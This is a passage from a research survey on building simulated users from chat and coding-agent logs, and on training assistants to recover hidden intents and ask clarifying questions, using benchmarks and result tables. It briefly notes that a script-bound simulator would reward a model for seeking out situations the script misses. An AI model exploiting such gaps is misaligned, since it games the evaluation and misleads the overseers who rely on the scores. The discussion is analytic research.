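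When seven models attempted the tasks, Intent Coverage was between 0.70 and 0.72 for six of them and 0.68 for GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues take the narrow range as evidence that the simulated user treated the models alike. The simulated user also left out more than a quarter of the original requests, though sometimes for a good reason. Wu and colleagues suggest that coverage was lower with GPT-5.5 because a capable agent often does the work before the simulated user has cause to mention it. By the same logic, the simulated user would score poorly with an assistant that guessed every hidden intent correctly.

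Intent Coverage scores the simulated user against the list of requests, but nothing tests whether that list matches what the person wanted. If the researchers had recorded a change of mind as an original wish, a simulated user that repeated it would still score perfectly.

### From a test to training material

SWE-Together was built as a test, and its 109 tasks are very few to train on. If the 363,624 tasks in AgentLogs survived at the same 0.97% rate, they would yield about 3,500 episodes. Wu and colleagues say that their method works best when the user's goals are clear and gives limited coverage of ambiguous tasks, which are the ones that call for questions. Dropping sessions in which the user wrote most of the code probably reduces that coverage further, since some of those users must have taken over because the agent had misunderstood them.

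Some researchers avoid logs altogether because of these costs. Tack and colleagues considered it too expensive to collect and label intents for every message, so they built their conversations backwards from tasks that already had a checkable answer.

Training and test episodes also have to come from different users, not just different conversations. Otherwise a model could do well on the test by learning the habits of the people in it. Naous and colleagues used hashed IP addresses and countries to tell WildChat's users apart, then put all of a user's conversations in either the training, validation or test set. The method is imperfect because several people can share an address.

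The score also needs to change, because SWE-Together's main score measures the finished code, which gives a model little information about which question helped. *When and What to Ask* (2026) instead rewards each message. Each request has a list of points the model should ask about. The model gets −2.0 if it answers while it should still be gathering information. A question gets −0.8 if it covers none of the points, 0.8 if it covers some, and 1.0 if it covers all of them.

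If tone is the only point on the list for the landlord episode, asking "Firm or friendly?" would earn 1.0 and writing the letter immediately would earn −2.0. Asking "What exactly is wrong with the heating?" would earn −0.8, although any competent letter writer would want to know. That penalty is fair only if the list is complete, and a list recovered from a log almost never is. The researcher could instead give a reward of zero to questions about anything marked "Unknown".

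### Three errors and their symptoms

**Later details leak into the opening request.** This can happen when a language model tidies the user's wording. "Write a polite letter to my landlord about the heating" reads better than the original but includes "polite", a detail the user gave only later. Models can then succeed without asking anything. To check for this, a researcher can have a model answer the opening request many times with questions forbidden. If a model that used to write stern letters now writes mostly gentle ones, the request probably contains a leaked detail. In coding tasks, the leak can come from the files if the repository copy already contains the fix. Machine-written plans stored in place of the user's first message have much the same effect.

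**The first assistant's mistakes can become part of the intent.** Suppose the assistant made up a date in the stern draft, saying that the heating failed in November, and the user, who was worried about the tone, didn't correct it. A model that summarises the whole conversation may record November as a fact about the user, and the simulated user will then repeat it whenever asked.

One sign is a detail that doesn't come from any user message. Kim, Wu and Kim require a basis for every item, but that basis can be either the user's own words or a result the user implicitly approved. Under that rule, November might still get in because the user didn't object to it. Another sign is negative wording, such as "not so stern" or "no earthquakes", which reacts to a reply and wouldn't make sense to someone who hadn't read it.

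**The rubric can require something the user never asked for.** A language model writing the landlord rubric might add "apologises for the late rent", but the user gave the rent as a reason for caution and may have wanted to keep it out of the letter. Kim, Wu and Kim use a second model to look for such requirements, for example a criterion that requires a particular function name when any working function would do.

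Such demands are common enough that people should check for them. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), eight people audited 504 artificial conversations, each with a list of the details a model needed before it could answer. They found that the lists were padded with details that only confirmed what anyone would assume. In the landlord record, the equivalent would be "the letter should be in English", which would reward a model for asking an English-speaking user which language to write in. To repair the lists, a model could remove items but not add any. After the repair, 423 conversations were kept, and most of the 81 discarded had a fault other than padding.

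A rubric drawn from a conversation can also include requirements that the finished work can't meet. Wu and colleagues scored the code from the original sessions, where they could extract it, against their own rubrics, and only 73 of 93 solutions passed. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing or explaining the change to the user, neither of which can be seen in the code.

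The same check works for the letter, because the log contains a draft the user rejected for its tone and a later one the user shortened without mentioning tone again. The later draft is only a rough guide, since the user may have settled for it. Still, a rubric that fails it is probably too strict, and one that passes the stern first draft is too lenient.

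## Simulating answers to questions the log never contained

When a new model asks a question instead of drafting a stern letter, the tenant's recorded messages no longer fit as replies. The simulated user has to answer from the record the researcher wrote, which may not contain the answer.

Suppose the model asks, "Should it be firm or friendly?" The record lists a gentle letter as a hidden detail, so the simulated user can say "Friendly, please." If the model instead asks, "Has he been told before?", that is a good question because a first notice and a third reminder are different letters. The tenant knew the answer, but it appears nowhere in the log. The simulated user could say it has no preference, make up an answer, or end the episode.

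Many real users would reasonably answer a question about length with "I don't mind", but that is a strange answer to a question of fact. If the simulated user says "Leave that out" instead, the model has used a turn on a sensible question without getting the fact. Over many episodes, training would discourage the model from asking about facts it needs.

A made-up answer keeps the conversation going and gives the assistant information to use. But it can conflict with the rest of the log. If the simulated user says "Yes, four times, and he ignores me", a gentle letter is no longer the obvious choice. The made-up answers may also be skewed. If the language model playing the tenant nearly always says yes, the assistant could learn to stop asking and assume that landlords already know.

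Ending the episode when the model asks something the log can't answer avoids inventing a reply, but it loses those attempts. Suppose that in 100 attempts the model asks about tone in 30, asks something the log can't answer in 50, and writes the letter immediately in 20. If the researcher discards the 50, the model learns nothing about those questions, and if the researcher scores them as failures, it learns to ask only about things the original user happened to complain about.

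A combination of three approaches is probably best. When the model asks about a matter of taste that the log doesn't settle, the simulated user can leave the choice to the model. For common questions of fact, the researcher can write the answers in advance, mark them as invented, and make two copies of the episode, for example one in which the landlord has heard about the heating and one in which he hasn't. The judge then checks only that the letter fits the answer given. For rarer questions, the simulated user can make up an answer, as long as it keeps to that answer for the rest of the attempt and the researcher doesn't score that detail.

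### Starting from a complete specification

Missing answers are rarer if the researcher starts from a task whose requirements somebody has already written down. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 such tasks from three coding-agent benchmarks and gives the full requirements only to a simulated user. This user opens with a brief, vague request, comments on the agent's plan, and then adds requirements one at a time. It can also search and read the agent's files, so it can object to what the agent actually did. The original tests check whether the submitted code is correct.

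The researchers analysed thousands of messages in SWE-chat and modelled their simulated user's style on the expert nitpicker, whose messages are short and direct. However, what the simulated user wants comes from the existing tests, so the design shows how agents handle requests made piece by piece, but not what real people leave out of theirs.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at once and 26.7% when it had to get them from the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Part of the drop may depend on how the user is simulated. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% with Opus 4.7 as the nitpicker, 30.7% with GPT-5.5 as the nitpicker, and 29.3% with a neutral user who gave requirements when asked. The first result is only five or six tasks out of 75 below the other two, so the difference could be chance.

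A language model labeled the causes of 287 failed attempts. In about 12% of its labels, the cause was that the simulated user never mentioned a requirement the agent needed. Raghavendra and colleagues count these as probable faults in the test. In training, these faults would penalize the agent for the simulated user's omission, unless the agent could have learned the requirement by asking.

### Replaying a recorded user

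SWE-WhatIf extracts a list of the user's intents from recorded coding sessions. Each intent has *criteria*, which define what would satisfy it, and may also have conditions for raising or dropping it. During a replay, each intent is in one of several states.

| State | Meaning | Landlord example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Its conditions don't hold yet | The rent reduction, before the tenant has read a mild draft |
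| Open | The simulated user may now bring it up | The rent reduction, after a mild draft |
| Raised | The simulated user has brought it up | The letter about the heating, from the first message |
| Dropped | It no longer applies | The letter to the landlord, once the tenant learns that an agency handles repairs |
| Abandoned | The simulated user has given up on it | A gentle letter, after four more stern drafts |

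The system also marks each criterion as met or unmet, and an intent is satisfied when all its criteria are met. After every agent turn, the simulator takes three steps:

1. **Assess.** A language model compares the agent's work with the criteria of the intents already raised and with the conditions of the blocked ones.
2. **Update.** Fixed rules, with no language model involved, change the states. For example, a raised intent becomes abandoned if none of its criteria change for four agent turns in a row.
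3. **Respond.** A language model chooses which open or unsatisfied intents to mention and writes a message in the user's style. A simple program has measured that style from the recording, including typical length, punctuation, and whether the user says "please".

The replay ends when every intent is satisfied, dropped or abandoned, or when nothing has changed for seven agent turns.

In one recording, a programmer wanted a command to print its help text when someone typed an argument without a flag (a word that tells the command how to read the argument). The programmer also wanted the change on a separate branch, a review of the code, and, after reading a suggestion in a review, a short hint explaining why the help text appeared. Kim, Wu and Kim replayed this with a new agent. The agent's first version of the change also printed the help text when there was a flag, so the simulated user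 asked for a correction. The agent then reported that it couldn't run the programmer's review command, a problem that never arose in the recording, and the simulated user told it to review the code itself. That review didn't include the suggestion to add a hint, so the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the review did include the suggestion, and the simulated user asked for the hint.

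So the simulator can respond sensibly to an event that isn't in the log if the event relates to a recorded intent. Questions with no such link are harder. The instructions describe an agent's question as "an invitation, not an obligation" and tell the simulated user when to answer and what to say otherwise. The simulator doesn't react to anything if the recording has no relevant evidence. If a new letter opened with a joke about frozen pipes, the simulated tenant would ignore it, because the original tenant never saw a joke.

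### How close the simulated replies came

Kim, Wu and Kim tested the system on 89 recorded sessions, 65 from SWE-Together and 24 from SWE-chat. They compared it with SWE-Together's simulator and its script of recorded messages and triggers. They also compared it with an adapted version of SWE-Interact's simulator and a plain simulator that received a list of goals and an instruction to reply as the user. These two simulators used the intents that SWE-WhatIf had extracted. GPT-5.6 Luna simulated the user in every case.

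In the similarity test, each simulator read a recorded session up to one of the user's replies and wrote its own version of that reply. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how closely the version matched the real reply in content and style. The researchers rescaled the average rating *r* to 100 × (*r* − 1) / 4. They also had each simulator write three replies in a row.

The other test compared two agents on each session. The careful agent had instructions to avoid the actions that the recorded user had objected to, and the careless agent had instructions to repeat them. A faithful simulated user should have an easier time with the careful one. The score for each replay was

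score = *s* × (*n*ᵣₑₐₗ + 1) / (*n*ₛᵢₘ + 1)

where *s* is the percentage of goals met and the two *n*s count the messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals and the real user sent five messages, three simulated messages give a score of 80 × 6/4 = 120, and seven give 60. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the careful agent scored higher, with ties counting as half, so 50% means that the simulator didn't distinguish the two.

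The table also shows, for four kinds of error, the percentage of these replays in which each simulator made at least one.

| Measure | SWE-WhatIf | SWE-Together | SWE-Interact | Goal list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, single reply | 53.2 | 51.3 | 35.0 | 26.3 |
| Similarity, three replies | 44.9 | 40.4 | 31.4 | 24.8 |
| Careful agent's win rate | 66.3% | 55.6% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Premature: asks for something before the real user did | 33.1% | 12.9% | 53.4% | 77.5% |
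| Extra: asks for work the real user never wanted | 52.2% | 44.9% | 70.2% | 64.0% |
| Passive: lets the agent go on where the real user stepped in | 5.6% | 96.1% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Omitted: leaves out a request that still applies | 21.3% | 35.4% | 23.6% | 18.5% |

With SWE-WhatIf as the simulator, the careful agent won on 52 sessions and lost on 23, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The other three win rates could be due to chance. SWE-Interact's low rate isn't much evidence against its design, because Kim, Wu and Kim switched off its ability to read the agent's files so that all four simulators had the same information. The error rates are also approximate, because they were assigned by a language model whose agreement with one of the researchers was moderate to good (kappa 0.65).

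SWE-Together's simulator becomes passive because its script covers only the conversation that took place. If the new model asks whether the landlord has already been told, or writes a friendly letter about the wrong room, nothing in the script fits. The simulator still has to reply after every turn, so it accepts the work or tells the model to carry on. A passive user makes a bad model look better than it is. In training, it would also reward the model for finding situations that the script doesn't cover.

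Premature requests do more harm in episodes that teach a model to ask questions. If a simulated tenant says "I'm behind on rent, by the way" in the second message, the model no longer has a reason to ask about tone. This sort of thing happened in more than three-quarters of replays with a plain list of goals, and in a third even with SWE-WhatIf.

### What a similarity of 50 means

A similarity of 50 corresponds to an average rating of 3 out of 5. Under the judge's instructions, a reply gets a content rating of 3 if it adds a request, leaves one out, or is a different kind of message, such as a question instead of an order. SWE-WhatIf's single replies scored 49.5 on content alone. That average could mean that the typical reply added or omitted about one request, or that half the replies were perfect and half were about something else entirely.

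These simulators also had the real replies to work from. SWE-Together's script contains the user's later messages word for word, and SWE-WhatIf's list of intents comes from the recorded conversation. The test therefore measures how well they reproduce a user whose replies are already known. Questions the log can't answer are harder, so similarity should be lower on them, but nobody can measure it without the user.

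However, nobody knows what a perfect simulator would score, because the same programmer, replying to the same agent a week later, would word things differently and might raise another point first. If people scored 70 when matched against their own earlier replies, the simulator's 53 would be respectable.

In the study that comes nearest to asking the real person, 16 people replayed part of their own coding sessions with three agents. They read the messages their simulated selves had sent and marked 49% as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Thirteen of the 16 agreed that the simulated self asked for things and reacted as they did. Three complained that it kept insisting on something after they would have dropped it. The study is small and each replay had at most three simulated replies, but it covers replies to agent behaviour that the recordings never contained.

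A single simulated reply is weak evidence of what a particular person wanted. Averages over many sessions are safer because random errors cancel out, but systematic errors remain, such as asking for extra work in half of all replays. To check the averages, Kim, Wu and Kim ranked five coding models with their simulator and compared the order with Agent Arena, a leaderboard that uses real users' sessions. The two rankings agreed on nine of the ten pairs of models, while SWE-Together's ranking agreed with Agent Arena's on eight. That is encouraging, but the advantage over SWE-Together is only one pair.

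### Users who reveal too much

Simulated users also differ from real ones in ordinary chat. Liu, Yun and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a person had worked on one task for at least four messages. They reduced each to a line such as "create a resume for an accounts assistant position" and had seven simulated users attempt the same task with a chatbot. Six came from three general models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3), which each played two roles, "a human user" and a character written to suit the task. The seventh was UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on WildChat to write like a user.

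Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, UserLM wrote 90, and the general models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The general models also revealed much more about their supposed families, pasts and plans. They must have made these details up, since they had only a one-line description of the task. Giving them a tailored character moved them further from real users on this measure. UserLM was the closest.

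In the landlord episode, a general model simulating the user and given the unpaid rent as background would probably mention it early, and might invent other details, such as a sick child and a broken boiler. An assistant trained with this simulated user would learn to expect people to explain their situation without being asked.

UserLM's vocabulary was much narrower than that of real users, and in conversations about job applications it didn't mention the colleagues and clients that real applicants do. Its overall lead is partly expected, because many of the test conversations came from the collection it was trained on.

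### Labels written with hindsight

A simulated user can become a poor test of a new assistant if it is told how the original conversation went. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop where a user makes a vague request and the assistant recommends one of two products. Users buy the good product 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the bad one 20%. The assistant in the log recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase.

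Suppose a researcher labels each logged conversation "bought" or "didn't buy" and trains a simulator to act out the label. To test a new assistant, the researcher draws labels in the logged proportions, half and half. The new assistant always recommends the good product, and real users would buy 80% of the time. The simulated users buy only 50% of the time, or 0.625 of the true rate, because the label fixes the outcome before the new assistant speaks, even though that outcome depended on the old assistant's choices as well as the user.

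In the landlord example, the equivalent mistake would be to record "this user complains that the letter is too stern", because the simulated user might then complain about a gentle letter too. Recording "this user wants a gentle letter" is safe only if the tenant wanted one before the chat began. By the invented numbers used earlier, about one in five such records fails that test, and the simulated user will then want a gentle letter even in conversations where the tenant would never have come to want one.

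Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. The researcher can give the simulator only facts that were settled before the conversation. The simulator can infer the user's mood and aims again at each turn from the conversation so far. Or the researcher can give it a description of the new assistant, so that its replies aren't based on the old one.

Tennenholtz and colleagues compared simulated conversations with real ones from WildChat, where users averaged 4.3 turns. A simulator trained with summaries of whole conversations averaged 7.4 turns, while one that updated the user's state at every turn averaged 4.8. Real users refined their requests step by step in 48% of conversations, compared with 29% for the summary-trained simulator and 30% for the turn-by-turn one. They write that their method resolves the distortions, but it made almost no difference to how often simulated users refined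 their requests.

It did better in a more demanding test, in which people shopped for shoes with assistants that had different characters. The researchers trained simulators on conversations with some assistants and tested them on others. With a very terse assistant, real shoppers wrote 11.7 words per turn. The standard simulator wrote 25.4, and its messages sounded unhappy more than twice as often as the real shoppers' did. A simulator that combined turn-by-turn updates with a description of the assistant wrote 11.8 words per turn and sounded unhappy nearly as often as the real shoppers. This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers could compare the simulators' messages with real people's replies to assistants that were not in the training data.

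### Assistants trained with more realistic users

A realistic simulator is only useful for training if it produces a better assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. Some practised with a general model instructed to play a user, in three versions of increasing realism. Another practised with a model trained on users' messages in WildChat. Every simulator received a one-sentence goal that was hidden from the assistant, and the two judge models that scored each conversation received it too.

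The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing and choose between two assistants' replies at every turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the simplest role-player 57% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with that role-player to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance.

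An automatic test on 1,024 held-out WildChat conversations ranked the assistants in the same order. Assistants trained with three increasingly realistic role-players beat the untrained assistant 55%, 60% and 61% of the time, while the one trained with the WildChat simulator beat it 68% of the time. Using a larger model as the WildChat simulator raised that to 75%, but larger role-players brought no clear gain. Part of the WildChat simulator's advantage may come from its training data being similar to the test. That can't explain the result of the study with people, although its participants never tried the assistants trained with the two more realistic role-players.

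So learning from logs made the simulated user modestly better for training a small assistant on writing tasks. Suh and colleagues rewarded good replies in general, not good questions, so their results don't show whether the assistant learned to ask. Like any simulator with a one-sentence goal, theirs would have to invent an answer to "Has he been told before?", but it did learn how real users phrase things and withhold information.

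They also found that testing an assistant with a different simulated user is an easy way to tell whether it has adapted to the one it trained with. When the simplest role-player acted as the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator scored 88.7. When the WildChat simulator acted as the user, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5, a gap of nearly ten points that the first test did not show.

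## Training models on recovered intents

A researcher can use a recovered intent to improve a model in three ways. After establishing that the landlord user wanted a gentle letter, for example, the researcher can train the model to write gentle letters in reply to such requests, train a second model to give stern letters low scores, or train the model to ask about tone before it writes.

The best choice depends on how many users share the wish. Suppose a letter in the wrong tone wastes five minutes of a user's time and answering a question takes half a minute. If 30% of users want a gentle letter and the model always writes a stern one, users lose an average of 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 minutes, so the model should ask. If only 5% want a gentle letter, the average loss is 0.25 minutes, so the model should write a stern letter without asking. If 95% want one, it should write a gentle letter without asking.

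### Writing a better first answer

Liu and colleagues tried using complaints from users to improve models' first answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to WildChat and LMSYS requests whose original replies had drawn complaints. In one version it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the old reply and the complaint. As a control, it answered randomly chosen requests, seeing only the request.

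The researchers then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to produce the new answers from the requests, using 20,000 conversations for each version. In the landlord case, the version with the complaint would teach a model to answer "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating" with a gentle letter, while the version without it would teach the model to answer as GPT-4o-mini does by default.

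They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which collects difficult requests from the same source as WildChat. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table shows the results for training on WildChat, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.01 |
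| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before any training. Training on LMSYS also lowered both models' scores on WildBench, but it raised only Vicuna's on MT-Bench. The drop on WildBench also appeared when the researchers regraded the Vicuna models with WildBench's own grading instructions.

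Liu and colleagues also tried a method that ignores the content of users' feedback, encouraging logged replies that drew praise and discouraging those that drew complaints. With WildChat data, it barely changed Vicuna's scores (6.15 and 24.29) and helped Mistral much less than imitating GPT-4o-mini did. Some of this weakness may come from the poor feedback labels, which the team used to sort the conversations for every version except the random one.

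The researchers offer two explanations for the drop on WildBench but tested neither. Training on complaints may help only with easy questions, and WildBench's questions are harder and more than five times as long. Or WildBench's users may state clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may stop following instructions closely.

The difficulty of the questions would better explain why training failed to help than why it hurt. The two Mistral models trained on complained-about requests differed only in whether GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaint, yet one scored 20 points lower. The idea about unspoken wishes fits that gap better. A model trained to answer a bare request with a letter alluding to unpaid rent learns to add things the user hasn't said. That might please some people who write vague requests, but it would be a mistake when the request is long and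 precise.

However, the answers written with the complaint may simply have been worse. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer using a *reward model*, which is trained to score replies so that its scores can guide the training of another model. When the reward model was given only the WildChat request, it scored the answer written with the complaint higher in 9% of cases, which is unsurprising because it had no information about what the user had wanted beyond the request. But when it was given the complaint as well, it still scored that answer higher in only 44% of cases. GPT-4o-mini may have stayed too close to the reply it was revising, which a weaker model had usually written.

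A further experiment could separate these explanations by giving GPT-4o-mini the request with the user's wish worked into it ("Write a gentle letter...") without showing it the old reply. If a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers still did badly on WildBench, the problem would be teaching models to infer wishes, not the quality of the rewriting.

Until someone tests this, using complaints to train better first answers seems safest when most users share the wish behind the complaint. Most may share the wish behind "Half as long", but they probably don't share the one behind "Softer, I'm behind on rent".

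### Scoring answers

A reward model can learn from many users' reactions and then score answers to requests that no user has reacted to. *WildReward* trains such a model on 186,000 examples from an enlarged version of WildChat. Each example contains a conversation, the assistant's reply and a label for how satisfied the user seemed.

The researchers built the examples in five steps:

1. Fixed rules removed conversations that were not in English or Chinese, had more than 20 earlier turns, or depended on images, documents or outside tools. They also removed very short requests and replies.
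2. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the follow-ups into rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction.
3. A neutral follow-up became positive if it closely resembled a message with positive feedback within two turns of it. This added about 12,310 positive examples.
4. The language model looked for complaints about refusals that had been justified, and the researchers corrected 572 of these.
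5. The researchers discarded the remaining neutral messages.

The four remaining labels become scores from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). For each reply x, the reward model estimates the probability that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The final score is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to a stern letter, the letter scores 2.5. This lets the model learn that a correction is better than a rejection without assuming that the steps between labels are equal.

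The 572 corrected refusals made up 0.3% of the data. Without them, a smaller version of the reward model recognised a refusal as the better answer to a harmful request in 28.5% of cases, compared with 90.4% when they were included. The result shows that a small number of misread reactions can train a model to prefer the wrong answer, though refusals may be unusually sensitive to them.

The larger reward model had mixed results on standard tests of picking the better of two answers. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight rival models. On RewardBench, it was right 86.0% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the best rival.

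The researchers then used the reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 requests, and the reward model picked the best and worst. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then raised the probability of the best answer relative to the worst. The Llama model's average score over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model picked the answers. The largest gains came on two tests of open-ended requests. Users' reactions therefore carry information about answer quality in general.

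They may carry less information about hidden intents in this data because of how the researchers labelled and tested it. The instructions tell gpt-oss-120b to look for strong evidence in the user's message, but when the message is unclear, they also allow it to judge the reply, marking a good one as positive and a poor one as a rejection. Some labels may therefore record the model's opinion of the reply rather than the user's. For example, if the tenant had ignored the stern letter and asked about something else, the model could have marked the letter as a success because it was well written.

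The team also tested whether the reward model could tell which replies real users had liked. On 948 conversations it had not seen in training, it did better than conventional reward models. However, two of the researchers had first removed complaints that seemed to reflect personal preference instead of an objectively poor reply. The tenant's wish for a gentle letter is a personal preference, so the test can't measure how well the model handles complaints like that.

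A reward model that is given only the request and the reply also has to score replies for the average user. It might learn that stern letters to landlords often annoy people, but it could not distinguish this tenant from one who wants to threaten legal action. It has little basis for scoring clarifying questions either, because the chatbots in WildChat rarely asked any.

### Comparing an answer with its rewrite

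*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined complaints with what could be learned about each user. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, and 26.5% of all user messages refined or corrected an earlier request. That is 36% of follow-ups, about twice the 17% that the WildReward team counted as negative in a sample of 10,000. The two figures measure somewhat different things because Jin and colleagues also included added details and clarifications.

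A Llama model then used each such message to revise the reply that had drawn it. The model in training learned through DPO to prefer the revision to the original. A language model also summarised each user's tastes from their conversations, and the model in training received this summary, or *persona*, along with the request.

The follow-ups in this data don't quite match the replies. Jin and colleagues did not want to train on the output of OpenAI's models, so they kept WildChat's user messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from the Llama model. The tenant's "Softer" could now follow a letter that was already gentle. The researchers discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original, which should remove some of these cases, and applied a further quality filter.

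That filtering mattered most. The trained models gained 23.4 points on a test built from real users' conversations and 17.7 on standard tests, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without filtering.

In the test on real users' conversations, OpenAI's o3 read the earlier conversations of 100 WildChat users and judged whether each user would prefer the tested model's reply or ChatGPT's. The original Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons. A version trained on new answers written without the complaint won 46.3%, and a version trained on revisions guided by the complaint won 52.0%. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of open-ended requests, these versions scored 34.7 and 35.2, respectively.

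So the complaint itself added about six points when the test accounted for the user's tastes, and almost nothing when it didn't. Ten people who judged 50 replies each also preferred the complaint-trained model to the original Llama model 72.6% of the time. But they were guessing what someone else would have liked, and they did not compare the complaint-trained model with the version trained without complaints.

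These gains contrast with the losses Liu and colleagues saw on WildBench. Several differences could explain this. Jin and colleagues filtered out bad revisions and trained on pairs of answers, which worked better in their experiments than imitating the good answer alone. They also tested on requests from people whose tastes were partly known, whereas WildBench provides only the request. No experiment varies these differences one at a time.

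They also tried a method for requests that drew no complaint. The Llama model generated 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona chose the best and the worst. Compared with scoring that ignored the persona, this raised the win rate for matching a user's tastes from 52.7% to 61.0%, but raised AlpacaEval only from 77.0 to 77.9. A persona can record that someone likes polite, formal prose, but it would not record that they are behind on rent this month unless they had mentioned it in another conversation.

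Both teams found that variety among users helps. Jin and colleagues got better results from conversations with 1,268 people than from a similar amount of data from 10. The reward models in *WildReward* also improved when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users. This is another reason to cap the share of any dominant contributor, such as Entire.io's repository in SWE-chat.

### Learning from the follow-up word by word

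Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model, labels or rewritten answers. They show a model the user's follow-up as a "future user message" and measure how this changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the earlier reply. In the notation for the landlord log, the signal for a token in the draft m₁ is

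A = log [ P(token | u₁, u₂, earlier tokens) / P(token | u₁, earlier tokens) ]

Training makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the word "demand" a probability of 0.20 after reading the request, but 0.05 if it has also read the follow-up "Softer, I'm behind on rent". Then A = log(0.05 / 0.20) = −1.39, and training lowers the probability of "demand". If the follow-up raises the probability of "grateful" from 0.05 to 0.10, A is 0.69 and training makes "grateful" more likely.

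In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?" and objects when the assistant replies "YES, water is wet". The penalty falls mainly on the unnecessary words. When a follow-up was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the signal was close to zero in the examples they checked. If this holds generally, the method would need less filtering than others.

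The researchers trained four small models on about 50,000 reactions from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat conversations in which users reacted to the replies. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard mathematics and coding questions. When trained on a random sample of WildChat conversations instead, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and fell slightly, to 13.4, on the mathematics and coding questions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding.

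By comparison, training Qwen3-4B to copy the assistant's replies in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those replies came from older, weaker models, and users had often disliked them.

Learning from complaints doesn't have to make a model less obedient. All four models improved on IFEval, which checks whether models follow explicit instructions, though by at most 1.3 points. One reason may be that many complaints only repeat an instruction the assistant ignored, as in the yes-or-no example. Such complaints teach obedience but don't reveal a hidden intent.

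Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method increases the user's satisfaction. One assumption is that a model shown the follow-up will favour the replies most likely to have prompted it. Under that assumption, a request for a softer letter would make stern letters more likely, because stern letters prompt such requests. In practice, the model is prompted to use the follow-up as guidance, so softer letters become more likely. The test results therefore support the method better than the proof does.

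The method doesn't determine when a wish arose. If the user adds "Actually, ask for a rent reduction too", the signal can penalise a letter for omitting something the user hadn't yet thought of. The researchers also warn that the method can't distinguish ordinary users from people trying to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

It is also unlikely to teach a model to ask about a hidden intent. If the model's input includes "Softer, I'm behind on rent", it already contains the answer to "Firm or friendly?", so the model has no reason to ask. An answer rewritten with the complaint in view has no need for the question either. Both methods push a model towards guessing better, whereas teaching it to ask requires scoring the question itself.

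### Scoring a question by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues turned their proposal to judge questions by their eventual results into such a score. It covers a group of users who sent the same request but wanted different things, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The model produces several candidate replies to the request. Some are questions and one is a direct answer.
2. For each question, a simulated user replies on behalf of each person in the group, knowing what that person wants.
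3. The model gives its final answer to each person.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of people who got what they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

DPO then trains the model to prefer the candidates with higher scores.

Suppose ten tenants ask for a letter about the heating, and seven want it stern while three want it gentle. Writing everyone a stern letter satisfies seven, so it scores 0.7. Asking "Stern or gentle?" first can satisfy all ten, so it scores 1.0. Asking "What exactly is wrong with the heating?" doesn't settle the tone, and if the model then writes everyone a stern letter, it also scores 0.7. Ties are resolved in favor of writing the letter immediately, so the model shouldn't ask that question. It also shouldn't ask about tone if all ten tenants want stern letters, because both options would score 1.0. Training on these scores therefore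 teaches the model which questions to ask and when to answer without asking.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Several annotators had recorded the answers they expected, and 1,172 of the 1,960 test questions were ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which compare the model's answers with the annotators'. The last three systems always ask a question before answering.

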